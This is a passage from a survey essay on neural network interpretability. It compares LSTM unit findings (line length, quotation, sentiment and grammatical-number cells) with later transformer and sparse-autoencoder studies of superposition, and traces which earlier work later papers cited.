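Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went back to the individual channels and inspected all 96 by hand:

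| What the channel appeared to represent | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future movement of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future movement of the player in one direction | 10 |
| Two or more directions of movement combined | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No pattern found | 21 |

The researchers labelled about 78 per cent of the channels, compared with Karpathy's estimate of 5 per cent for character-level LSTMs. But 29 of the labelled channels mix several directions, and the researchers assigned the labels by eye, as Karpathy had, so they tested the labels by intervening.

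They first erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step, but still let the current image of the board influence them. Doing this to the 59 channels for box movement, player movement and combined directions lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen movement channels, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

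They then changed channel values to make the network choose a different move. Changing the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the 2024 box probe, a difference within the margins of error. For the player's own movement, the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and the probe in 20.7 per cent. In these interventions, single channels therefore worked at least as well as the learned directions.

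Reading the channels also made the weights easier to interpret. For example, a channel for rightward movement feeds itself through weights that extend a path by one square to the right. When the researchers multiplied such weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Obstacles put negative values into the movement channels, which travel back along a path and erase it. An autoencoder with a ReLU would need separate atoms for the positive and negative values of one channel.

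Some channels store moves that will happen soon, and others store moves further ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later move until the earlier one has happened. This matches what the toy models predict for features that are active together when there is room.

The network has 96 channels, more than enough to give each of the 16 features its own (four directions for boxes and four for the player, each in a short-term and a long-term version). Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four more networks that they trained from other random starts, so the alignment between features and channels was not luck. A language model has to keep track of far more properties, so success with single channels in Sokoban is weak evidence that single cells would be enough in a language model.

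### What would show superposition in an LSTM

The sparse autoencoders in these studies decomposed either transformer activations or synthetic vectors. None of the studies trained one on an LSTM language model or on Mamba or RWKV, two newer language models that also carry a state from one step to the next.

Besides rotation and accident, the training loss can also produce mixed cells without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition in transformers by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with an example of one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, three words remain possible whenever it is off, and the average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If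 it turns on for two features, two words always remain possible, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Language models, including LSTMs, train on this kind of loss, so it can favour mixed units in them too.

Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition by how many features a specified kind of decoder can recover per dimension. By this measure, a 512-cell LSTM is in superposition only if the decoder can recover more than 512 features. Dictionary size can't establish this, because the researcher chooses it and one broad atom often splits into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In the one-layer transformer, a single atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 atoms, and into more in larger dictionaries. A safer count would include only atoms that reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary, respond to clearly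 different properties of the text, and change the LSTM's predictions when removed.

The dictionary would also have to do better than simpler descriptions of the same memory. If the individual cells did equally well, with positive and negative values counted separately, other directions would be unnecessary. If 512 directions at right angles did equally well, a rotation would explain the mixed cells. If a dictionary trained on an untrained LSTM scored as high, the atoms might reflect only which characters the network had just read.

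A dictionary would also let researchers test whether overlap causes interference across many pairs of features at once. They could add one feature's atom to the LSTM's memory and measure how much worse the network becomes at using another feature. Under superposition, the damage should grow with the cosine between the two atoms, and atoms at right angles should interfere little. Adding the atom directly is better than waiting for the two features to occur together, because text that contains both may be harder to predict for other reasons.

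An LSTM also allows a test that a transformer does not, because its forget gates multiply every memory cell at each step. If an atom for quotations spreads over 100 cells, all 100 gates have to stay at similar values while a quotation is open, or the stored vector will turn away from the atom's direction. Researchers could multiply the atom by the recorded gates, character by character, and check whether it still points the same way at the end of the quotation. If it doesn't, the network must either be rewriting the feature as it goes or storing it in a form other than the atom.

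Finding fewer than 513 features would not rule out superposition, since an autoencoder can miss rare features or features stored by magnitude. But the experiment would take little compute. The smaller Pythia model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, and Karpathy and colleagues' largest single-layer LSTM has 512 cells. Cunningham and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 5 to 50 million activation vectors in under an hour on one graphics processor. The Linux source code alone would provide 6.2 million vectors.

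## Line length, quotation, sentiment and grammatical number re-examined

Without such an experiment on an LSTM, the closest later evidence comes from transformers. Since 2023, researchers have studied how transformers handle four properties that earlier work had tied to single LSTM units: the length of the current line, quotation marks, sentiment, and whether a subject is singular or plural.

Their results bear on two claims. The first is about a particular network, for example that a certain cell in the LSTM trained on *War and Peace* tracks line length. The second is that language models in general give such properties their own units. Karpathy and colleagues never made the second claim, and Karpathy's estimate that about 5 per cent of cells were interpretable hardly supports it, but readers can easily infer it from pictures of cells.

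A transformer can be a counterexample to the general claim, but it can't refute a finding about an LSTM. The two differ in several ways, any of which could explain why a transformer stores a property differently. A transformer has no gates and no single memory vector that it updates at each step. Its *attention heads* compare the current position with earlier ones and copy information from those that match. Most of the transformers in these studies are also much larger than the LSTMs, and they learned from different text. They read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, whereas the LSTMs with the line-length and quotation cells read characters.

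### Line length

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

The task is harder for Haiku than it was for the LSTM. Tokens vary in length and aren't labeled with their length, so the model can't count characters by adding one at each step. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines and estimate whether the next word will fit in the remaining space.

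In a dictionary of 10 million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that each responded to a different part of the line. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 also predicted the number of characters so far in the line almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a study that used only the probe might have reported a line-length direction.

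They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave one vector for each count from 1 to 150. These vectors lie along a twisting curve. Six principal components capture 95 per cent of their variance, and the ten features correspond to successive stretches of the curve.

A curve helps the model because it has to compare the count with a width that varies. An attention head compares two vectors through an inner product. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing rather than peak near the end of the line. Suppose the model placed both on a circle, at 2° per character. At character 45 of a 50-character line, the two vectors would be 10° apart. A head that rotated the count by 10° would align them, so its response would peak five characters before the end of a line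 of any width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work much like this. In the residual stream, the cosine between count and width vectors never rose much above 0.25. After one head's transformation, it reached nearly 1 when the count was slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more finely than any one could. A plain circle would also put neighbouring counts too close together, with a cosine of 0.9994 in the example. A curve that twists through more dimensions can keep them further apart.

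To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers zeroed the subspace containing it in one early layer and, for comparison, removed a random subspace of the same size. Zeroing the curve's subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose current line had 42 characters and replaced its activations with the average activations for other character counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

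The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to disrupt the model's line-break predictions. The heads that find the previous line break also respond to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

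The LSTM may still have tracked line length with a single cell. *War and Peace* has a line break about every 70 characters, so the LSTM could learn one typical width in its weights, and a threshold on one number might then be enough. But the linear probe's success raises doubt about whether the cell was the whole representation. If someone rotated Haiku's residual stream so that the probe's direction became a coordinate, that coordinate would rise steadily along each line and look much like a line-length cell, yet it would leave out most of the structure that the attention heads use. Karpathy and colleagues displayed one cell and did not report whether others carried the count in another form.

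Researchers could separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture by training an LSTM on text wrapped at many widths. If the count were then spread across several cells, the varying width would explain Haiku's curve better than attention does.

### Quotation marks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse transformers on Python code instead of analysing ordinary ones. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. This makes a model less likely to spread one feature over many units, because each unit has few connections.

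One of their tests gives the model a string that opens with a single or double quotation mark and checks whether it predicts the matching mark at the end. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do this task. Each node in the circuit is either a neuron or a *channel*, which is a single coordinate that a layer reads or writes.

The resulting circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer writes to two channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the current position, where it determines the closing mark. Across 20 tasks, removing only the nodes in a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

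A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), describes two neurons from the string-closing circuit, one that fires on double quotation marks and one that fires on single ones. This is consistent with the earlier account, because adding the two neurons' activations gives a signal for any quotation mark, and subtracting one from the other gives the type. So even in this circuit, a unit can appear to mean "double quotation mark" or "any quotation mark" depending on which coordinates a researcher inspects.

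The closest match to the LSTM's quotation cell is a channel that the attention head writes to. Across the training text, this channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example and that not all nodes are this clean.

To produce this value, an LSTM has to keep a record of the open quotation through every character, while the transformer can look back to the opening mark whenever it needs to. This difference matters more for counting. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, one of the sparse models averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text. If the text contains two open brackets, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.02 after 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary transformers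 of similar ability. An LSTM cell whose forget gate stays at 1 adds up its input instead of averaging it, so length alone would not weaken its count.

Because the training method pushes features onto few units, the circuit is weak evidence about what ordinary training does. Circuits in ordinary transformers with the same prediction loss were about 16 times as large on average. Even in the sparse models, nodes in more complex circuits often had several functions. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability.

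In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues tried to extend the result to an ordinary four-layer transformer. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with maps that translate activations between the two. They then gave the ordinary model a double-quoted string, set the sparse model's quotation-type channel to its value for a single mark, and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. Because they made the change along a direction in the ordinary model's activation space, the experiment shows that this direction affects the closing mark, but not that any one unit stores the quotation type.

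### Sentiment

Research on the LSTM's sentiment neuron left open how the language model would behave if researchers removed sentiment information while it processed text. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of removal on transformers in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, using GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

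They first used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in short film reviews made from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." The simplest method takes the average activation for positive adjectives and subtracts the average for negative ones. The most elaborate, Distributed Alignment Search, trains a direction so that swapping the value along it between a positive and a negative review changes the model's prediction as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosines between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. Each was spread over many coordinates, as expected in a residual stream.

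The directions differed more in their effects. Tigges and colleagues paired positive texts with negative ones, swapped only the value along each direction, and counted how often the prediction of Pythia-1.4B flipped:

| How they found the direction | Template reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed Alignment Search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
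| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Two clusters (k-means) | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The first method has an advantage because it trains the direction for this effect. But it trained only on template reviews, so memorisation alone does not explain its lead on the Stanford data. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting and storing sentiment in recurrent networks.

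For the removal test, the researchers used Stanford reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and every layer lowered accuracy to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model lost 76 per cent of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

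About half of this loss came from commas, which have no sentiment of their own. When Tigges and colleagues removed the direction only there, accuracy fell by 18 points. The model apparently summarizes a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation that follows and reads the summary later. Later words don't overwrite these summaries, though they can overwrite what an LSTM has stored.

The direction also responds to context, which a table of fixed sentiment scores for each word could not do. In 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", the researchers compared the negated word's value along the direction in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. For the k-means direction, the value changed sides between the two layers in 96 per cent of cases.

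These results partly support what the sentiment neuron suggested. In these transformers, much of the sentiment information lies along a single dimension, from negative to positive, but that dimension is not a unit. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. Adding the sentiment direction to it gives a "positive" direction and subtracting gives a "negative" one, so whether the plane contains one two-sided feature or two one-sided ones is partly a matter of description. The researchers also suspect that the sentiment feature could split into more specific kinds of sentiment.

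*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment, since the vector a researcher finds can vary with the data and with how the probe is trained. It compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event while varying how the language is used, to separate a shared direction from differences that depend on usage.

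### Grammatical number

Lakretz and colleagues had traced long-distance agreement to two LSTM units. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied agreement in Pythia-70M, using sentences with and without a phrase or clause between subject and verb. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, then treated each atom as a part of the model.

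They estimated how much each atom contributed to the choice of verb, kept the most important ones, and held the rest at their averages from layer 2 onwards. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few of the nodes from the circuit eliminated the preference.

The nodes included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, the part of each activation vector that the atoms miss. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the atoms alone did not explain its behaviour. Marks and colleagues chose a circuit with 86 nodes to label by hand, and it reproduced only 21 per cent of the preference. Some of its atoms detected the subject's number, some detected the start of a phrase or clause modifying the subject, and some promoted one verb form. The LSTM similarly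 divided the task, with a separate unit that tracked whether the main verb was still to come.

The comparison with neurons is open to Arora and colleagues' objection, because this study counted any coordinate as a "neuron", including those of the residual stream and the layer outputs. *RelP* (2025) introduced a better way to estimate each component's contribution, but that alone does not remove the gap, which is still about 100 features against 1,500 neurons for Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues also report results from two Gemma 2 models that further support their own choice of coordinates.

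*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to the LSTM one. In Pythia-1B, a model with 16 layers, the researchers found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. The model's preference for the correct verb, measured as its log probability minus that of the wrong verb, averaged 3.48 on sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet". Fixing the circuit at its average values reduced the preference to 0.76, a loss of 78 per cent. Giving the circuit the values it takes for a subject of the opposite number moved the preference to −2.29, which is 83 per cent of the change from replacing the subject itself.

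The head's output has 256 dimensions, but it carries this information along a single direction. Intervening on that direction had as much effect as intervening on the whole output, and intervening on the other 255 dimensions had almost none. The same 18 neurons and head also handled other sentence structures and examples from Wikipedia, with somewhat different scores, but failed on sentences with an added adverb.

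The ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns. Their activations for singular nouns are about the same as for words that aren't nouns, so the circuit seems to treat singular as the default, whereas the LSTM had dedicated units for both singular and plural. Yao and colleagues chose and pruned the circuit partly by hand, and they don't consider it the complete mechanism, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

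They also followed the circuit through training. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps, but the circuit kept changing after that. Two attention heads contributed most at first, and a different one had taken over by step 18,000. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the three most important heads were never the same at the end as at step 2,000. The circuits also generally came to rely on fewer neurons. The published ablations of the two LSTM number units used trained networks, so their results may describe the end of training better than its earlier stages.

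Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, asked whether a model uses the same feature for several languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They then trained probes to predict properties such as number, gender and tense in each language. For a given property, up to half of the 32 most influential autoencoder atoms were the same across languages.

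In Llama-3-8B, removing every atom shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' performance to 61 per cent on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these atoms reduced it to 64 per cent, so this quarter accounted for most of the drop. However, the experiment measured damage to the probes, not to the language model, and Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some atoms with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

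They therefore also changed single atoms while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one atom often gave the translation the opposite number, gender or tense and rarely altered the other properties, though for some properties one atom was often not enough. The researchers chose the atoms by hand and usually had to set them to values outside their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Bau and colleagues had the same problem when they changed units in LSTM translation models, though changing atoms was more selective.

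### Verdicts on the recurrent-era claims

In the table, "untested" means none of the studies named so far tested the claim. Verdicts on the LSTM claims rest only on experiments with LSTMs. A general claim counts as overturned if some language model has no single direction that holds the property. It counts as narrowed if one direction or a few units account for much of the property, or if the property has its own unit only under special training.

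| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in Karpathy and colleagues' LSTM tracks line length | Untested | They displayed the cell's values but did not score or remove it |
| Line length gets its own unit | Overturned | Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve in six dimensions |
| An LSTM can have a cell that tracks quotations | Upheld | Strobelt and colleagues also found units for quotation marks, in a different LSTM |
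| The LSTM relies on its quotation cell | Untested | No study removed the cell |
| Quotation gets its own unit | Narrowed | Gao and colleagues found such a channel in a model trained to have very few connections |
| The LSTM's sentiment neuron holds almost all its sentiment information | Narrowed | Donnelly and Roegiest classified reviews about as well without it |
| Sentiment gets its own unit | Narrowed | One direction has a large effect in Pythia, but it is spread over many coordinates |
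| Two LSTM units carry grammatical number past other nouns | Upheld | Removing them causes specific errors, and similar units appeared in retrained and Italian networks |
| Grammatical number gets its own unit | Narrowed | Pythia-1B uses a small set of neurons and one direction in an attention head |

Testing the remaining claims would require only the kind of ablation that Lakretz and colleagues applied to the number units. Researchers could hold the line-length cell at its average value and measure how much worse the LSTM predicts line breaks, then do the same with the quotation cell and closing quotation marks. If ablating either cell had little effect, they would still have to ablate groups of cells.

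## What later papers inherited and what they rediscovered

The evidence on whether later researchers got their ideas from the LSTM studies is in reference lists, acknowledgements and the names of people who worked on both the LSTM studies and the later papers. Experiments on networks can't show this, though they can show which claims about LSTM units hold up.

### How the history in *Toy Models of Superposition* changed

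The September 2022 version of Elhage and colleagues' toy-model paper has 57 references, four of which concern recurrent networks trained on text. It cites Karpathy and colleagues and Radford and colleagues for interpretable neurons. It also cites Donnelly and Roegiest, along with Morcos and colleagues, for doubts about such neurons, and Mikolov and colleagues for directions in word vectors.

They cited Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's article on image classifiers, *Feature Visualization* (2017), for polysemantic neurons. Its best-known example is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The paper therefore presents recurrent networks as a source of clear units, although Karpathy had written that a large portion of cells did nothing interpretable, and Hupkes and colleagues had described cells that encode several features.

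In the same version, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of "two separate origins" for the idea of superposition in neural networks. The first was the discovery of polysemantic neurons, for which superposition became one of the most plausible explanations. Here they cited *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on vision models by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. The second was *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019), which stores several complete models in the same weights. Olah was an author of *Feature Visualization*, *Zoom In* and the toy-model paper, so the main line of this history ran through his work on vision.

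The web page still carries the date 14 September 2022, but its authors have since rewritten the history:

| Subject | September 2022 version | Current web page |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of feature superposition | Polysemantic neurons | Arora and colleagues' work on word senses, extended by Goh, with polysemantic neurons as a parallel line |
| Sparse coding to find the features | A standard problem and a massive engineering challenge | The same, but earlier researchers had already tried it |
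| Main contribution | A direct demonstration of superposition | The same, in a case where superposition is the "ground truth" and more than a useful description |

Elhage and colleagues now call the word-sense research the earliest reference they know of. They also thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing them to related work they had "originally missed", but don't say which works each supplied.

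The change to the last row of the table matters for deciding what was new. Arora and Goh had shown that sparse sums of directions describe trained vectors well. Because the toy model's features were known, it could show that a network had stored more features than it had dimensions. Arora and colleagues had come close to this with their experiment on merged word pairs, where they also knew the true components. But they did not test when a network would overlap its features, which the toy model showed.

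The 2022 version also openly borrowed from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a shorter one. If `n` features share `m` dimensions and each is zero with probability `S`, a known lower bound from that field suggests that `m` must grow at least in proportion to

```
−n (1 − S) log(1 − S)
```

This limits how many features a network can hold in superposition. For a given sparsity, the number can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The limit rises by a factor of about 6.7 when features are active 0.1 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. It leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give the number of features for a particular network. Elhage and colleagues also say that its connection to their model is not entirely straightforward.

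### People who worked on both sides

The 2022 history of superposition does not name Gabriel Goh, although Goh was close to the project. Goh wrote *Decoding The Thought Vector*, which has a section on "sparse superposition", in 2016 and co-wrote *Zoom In* four years later. Elhage and colleagues thanked Goh for detailed feedback on the toy-model paper, and their list of open questions discusses another of Goh's essays, about features in linear models. They did not cite the 2016 post until later. Goh may have brought the idea into the vision group, but no document cited here shows this.

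Alec Radford's career connects the LSTM research to later work more directly. In 2015 Radford, Metz and Chintala found meaningful directions in the input space of an image generator. Two years later Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which Radford wrote with Goh, Olah and others in 2021, describes neurons that respond to famous people, emotions and regions of the world. Radford reported directions in one network and later single units in others, so the field did not simply move from units to directions.

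In 2023, Goh helped write *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had co-written the sentiment-neuron paper. Cunningham and colleagues then used its scoring method on sparse autoencoder atoms. The same year, Bricken and colleagues compared their own atoms with the multimodal neurons. They found atoms for Australia, Canada and Africa that vaguely resembled the "region neurons", but no clear counterpart to the emotion neurons.

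Researchers who had studied LSTM neurons also moved into the newer field. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote the 2018 studies led by Dalvi and by Bau. He later worked with Marks and others on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which used sparse autoencoders to study subject–verb agreement.

Dictionary learning came from a different line of work, much of it involving the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen. In 1997 Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to model the brain's visual system. Olshausen later co-wrote a 2019 paper that applied dictionary learning to word vectors and a 2021 paper, by Yun and colleagues, that applied it to a 12-layer transformer. The 2021 paper's title describes word representations as a "linear superposition of transformer factors". The 2022 toy-model paper cites neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 one.

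Olshausen also co-wrote the 2019 paper on superposing whole models, which Elhage and colleagues did cite as a separate origin. That same year, he and two of his coauthors, Cheung and Chen, looked for sparse directions in word vectors.

Bricken is a link between this tradition and the sparse autoencoders of 2023. He co-wrote a paper on sparse coding with Olshausen, alerted Elhage and colleagues to work they had missed, and became the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to that paper's statement of contributions, which Bricken (2025) reprints in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, he was the first to implement sparse autoencoders for the project and argued for their use.

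### The parallel history of sparse dictionaries

Researchers were already learning sparse dictionaries for language while others were still studying LSTM cells. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues released *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* in June 2015, the same month Karpathy and colleagues released their paper on LSTM cells. "Overcomplete" means that the new representation has more dimensions than the old one. Three years later, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in *SPINE*, five years before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

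Bricken and colleagues cited Arora and Goh for superposition, and Faruqui and Subramanian for dictionary learning. They did not cite the work of Trifonov and colleagues on the recurrent sentence encoder. It is missing from the bibliography of Bricken's thesis, which reprints the 2023 paper as a chapter, and from the references of the September 2022 toy-model paper.

Despite the omission, the two projects share sources. Trifonov and colleagues drew on Arora, Goh, k-SVD and the method of Makhzani and Frey, and Bricken and colleagues cited all four. The later autoencoders are thus related to the sentence encoder more through this common background than through direct influence.

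Reading Trifonov and colleagues could still have been useful, because they had already found two problems that researchers in 2023 had to check for. Some atoms were hard to interpret beyond their strongest examples, and sparse codes lost information. But Trifonov and colleagues got better results by building sparsity into the network, which might also have encouraged an approach that Bricken and colleagues tried and gave up.

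In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh mentioned a hypothesis that the decoder might carry out one step of a sparse coding algorithm, which would let an ordinary network read a sparse code. A similar idea returned when Bricken and colleagues described their encoder as a linear approximation to such an algorithm.

The step from the toy model to sparse autoencoders is the best-documented inheritance in this history. In a comment on the current web page of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge write that it inspired their work. They generated artificial features, mixed them sparsely, and found that a sparse autoencoder recovered them almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or trained too briefly. Sharkey then co-wrote the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Bricken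 and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with focusing on this method while they themselves were still exploring several.

### Lessons that researchers learned twice

Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021 that a unit's strongest examples can mislead, because BERT places similar sentences close together. Elhage and colleagues gave a similar warning for a different reason. Many neurons in one of their toy models had a large weight on a primary feature and smaller weights on secondary ones. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on open quotations and 0.3 on plural subjects, and each feature varies between 0 and 1. A plural subject alone cannot raise the neuron's activation above 0.3, so the neuron's ten strongest examples would all be quotations.

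They compared this pattern with an observation in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), an earlier paper from their group, but did not cite Bolukbasi and colleagues. The two explanations differ, so the second did more than repeat the first. A dictionary atom can have either problem.

A second lesson is that a probe can fail because it is trained to predict the wrong property. In 2017 Hupkes and colleagues could predict a running total from their GRU far better than the value of the current bracket. In 2022 Li, Hopkins and colleagues studied a transformer trained on random games of Othello. A nonlinear probe could classify each square as empty, black or white, but a linear probe could not, which seemed to be evidence against the idea that features are directions.

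Olah suggested that the network might use different features. In another comment on the page of Elhage and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports that the network represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let *m* be +1 for the mover's own piece and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The piece is black when *m* × *t* is +1, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives that product in all four cases. Editing the network's representation of the board along Nanda's directions made the model play legal moves for the edited position. Because the prediction came before the result, this is stronger support for linear features than a direction found after many attempts.

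Researchers also returned to the idea that a property is more credible if it appears in separately trained networks. Dalvi, Bau and their colleagues had ranked LSTM neurons this way. Bricken and colleagues matched each atom with the most similar atom from a second transformer and found a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of this gap may exist because each atom had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512. Bricken and colleagues cited *Convergent learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) as an earlier example of such comparisons, but did not cite the LSTM studies.

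The oldest of these lessons is that "distributed" can mean two things. Elhage and colleagues took an example from *Local vs. Distributed Coding* (Thorpe, 1989) of a network that must represent 16 items made from four shapes and four colours. A local code uses 16 units, one per item. A code with one unit per shape and one per colour needs eight. A binary code needs only four, but it cannot represent several items at once without confusion. Calling both the eight-unit and binary codes distributed hides the fact that only the binary one saves units by accepting interference. Studies of LSTMs that reported distributed information rarely made this distinction, so their findings are consistent with either code.

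### Whether mechanistic interpretability repeats older work

Mechanistic interpretability, which includes the work on superposition and sparse autoencoders, tries to explain a network's behaviour by analysing its internal parts. Stephen Casper argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that AI safety researchers had reinvented or renamed several existing ideas. One of his examples was that polysemanticity and superposition correspond to what others called entanglement. Research on *disentanglement* tries to give each independent property of the data, such as the lighting or angle of a face, its own coordinate.

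In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the confusion over the word "mechanistic" to a social divide between researchers who were already interpreting language models and a separate mechanistic community that formed alongside them.

The reference lists support the complaint about language research. Neither the September 2022 toy-model paper nor Bricken's thesis cites some of the most careful studies of what recurrent networks store: the work by Hupkes and colleagues on diagnostic classifiers, Dalvi and colleagues on neuron rankings, and Lakretz and colleagues on number units.

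The complaint about disentanglement is weaker. Elhage and colleagues included a section on disentanglement from the start and cited several of its main methods. Bricken and colleagues referred readers to *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Casper co-wrote, for more of this work.

They also replied that the two problems differ. Disentanglement usually looks for as many properties as there are dimensions, while superposition involves more properties than dimensions. In the two-unit memories used earlier, quotations and plural subjects can lie along rotated but orthogonal directions. Disentanglement solves this case by rotating the axes so that each feature gets its own coordinate. If three features lie 120° apart in the same memory, no rotation can do this, and giving each feature its own coordinate would mean dropping one.

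Bricken and colleagues had some practical evidence for this reply from SoLU, an activation function their group had designed to align features with neurons. SoLU made more neurons interpretable but apparently made others less so, as one would expect if the network had more features than neurons. But the reply holds only where superposition exists. No study has shown superposition in an LSTM language model, so "entangled" may be a good description of a mixed LSTM cell.

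The reply also doesn't answer the criticism as it applies to dictionary learning, because Faruqui, Arora and Goh had already looked for more directions than dimensions. The later papers added a demonstration with known features, much larger dictionaries, and tests on the activations that language models produce as they process text.

Repeated discovery also has some value as evidence, because two groups that reach the same conclusion without knowing of each other can't have simply followed each other's expectations. It has less value when the groups share sources, as the dictionary researchers did.

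A missing citation does not prove that the authors did not know a work. Goh's case shows how close a source can be to a paper that omits it, and Bricken and colleagues said they would not cover every related field. A citation doesn't prove influence either. Elhage and colleagues added Arora to their history after publishing their results.

The last column below covers the September 2022 version of *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, whichever later work states the lesson.

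| Lesson | Early statement | Later statement | Early work cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear examples may be unrepresentative | Karpathy's blog post (2015) | Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021); Elhage and colleagues (2022) | No, though both cite Karpathy's paper for interpretable neurons |
| Other units may carry the same information as a clear one | Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) | Mueller (2024) | Yes, in both, as a doubt about interpretable neurons |
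| One unit can encode several features | Hupkes and colleagues (2017) | Elhage and colleagues (2022) | No; both cite vision research |
| Features can be directions | Elman (1991); Mikolov and colleagues (2013) | Elhage and colleagues (2022) | Mikolov in both, Elman in neither |
| Sparse dictionaries can find unnamed directions | Arora and colleagues (2016); Goh (2016); Trifonov and colleagues (2018) | Bricken and colleagues (2023) | Arora and Goh only in the 2023 paper, Trifonov in neither |
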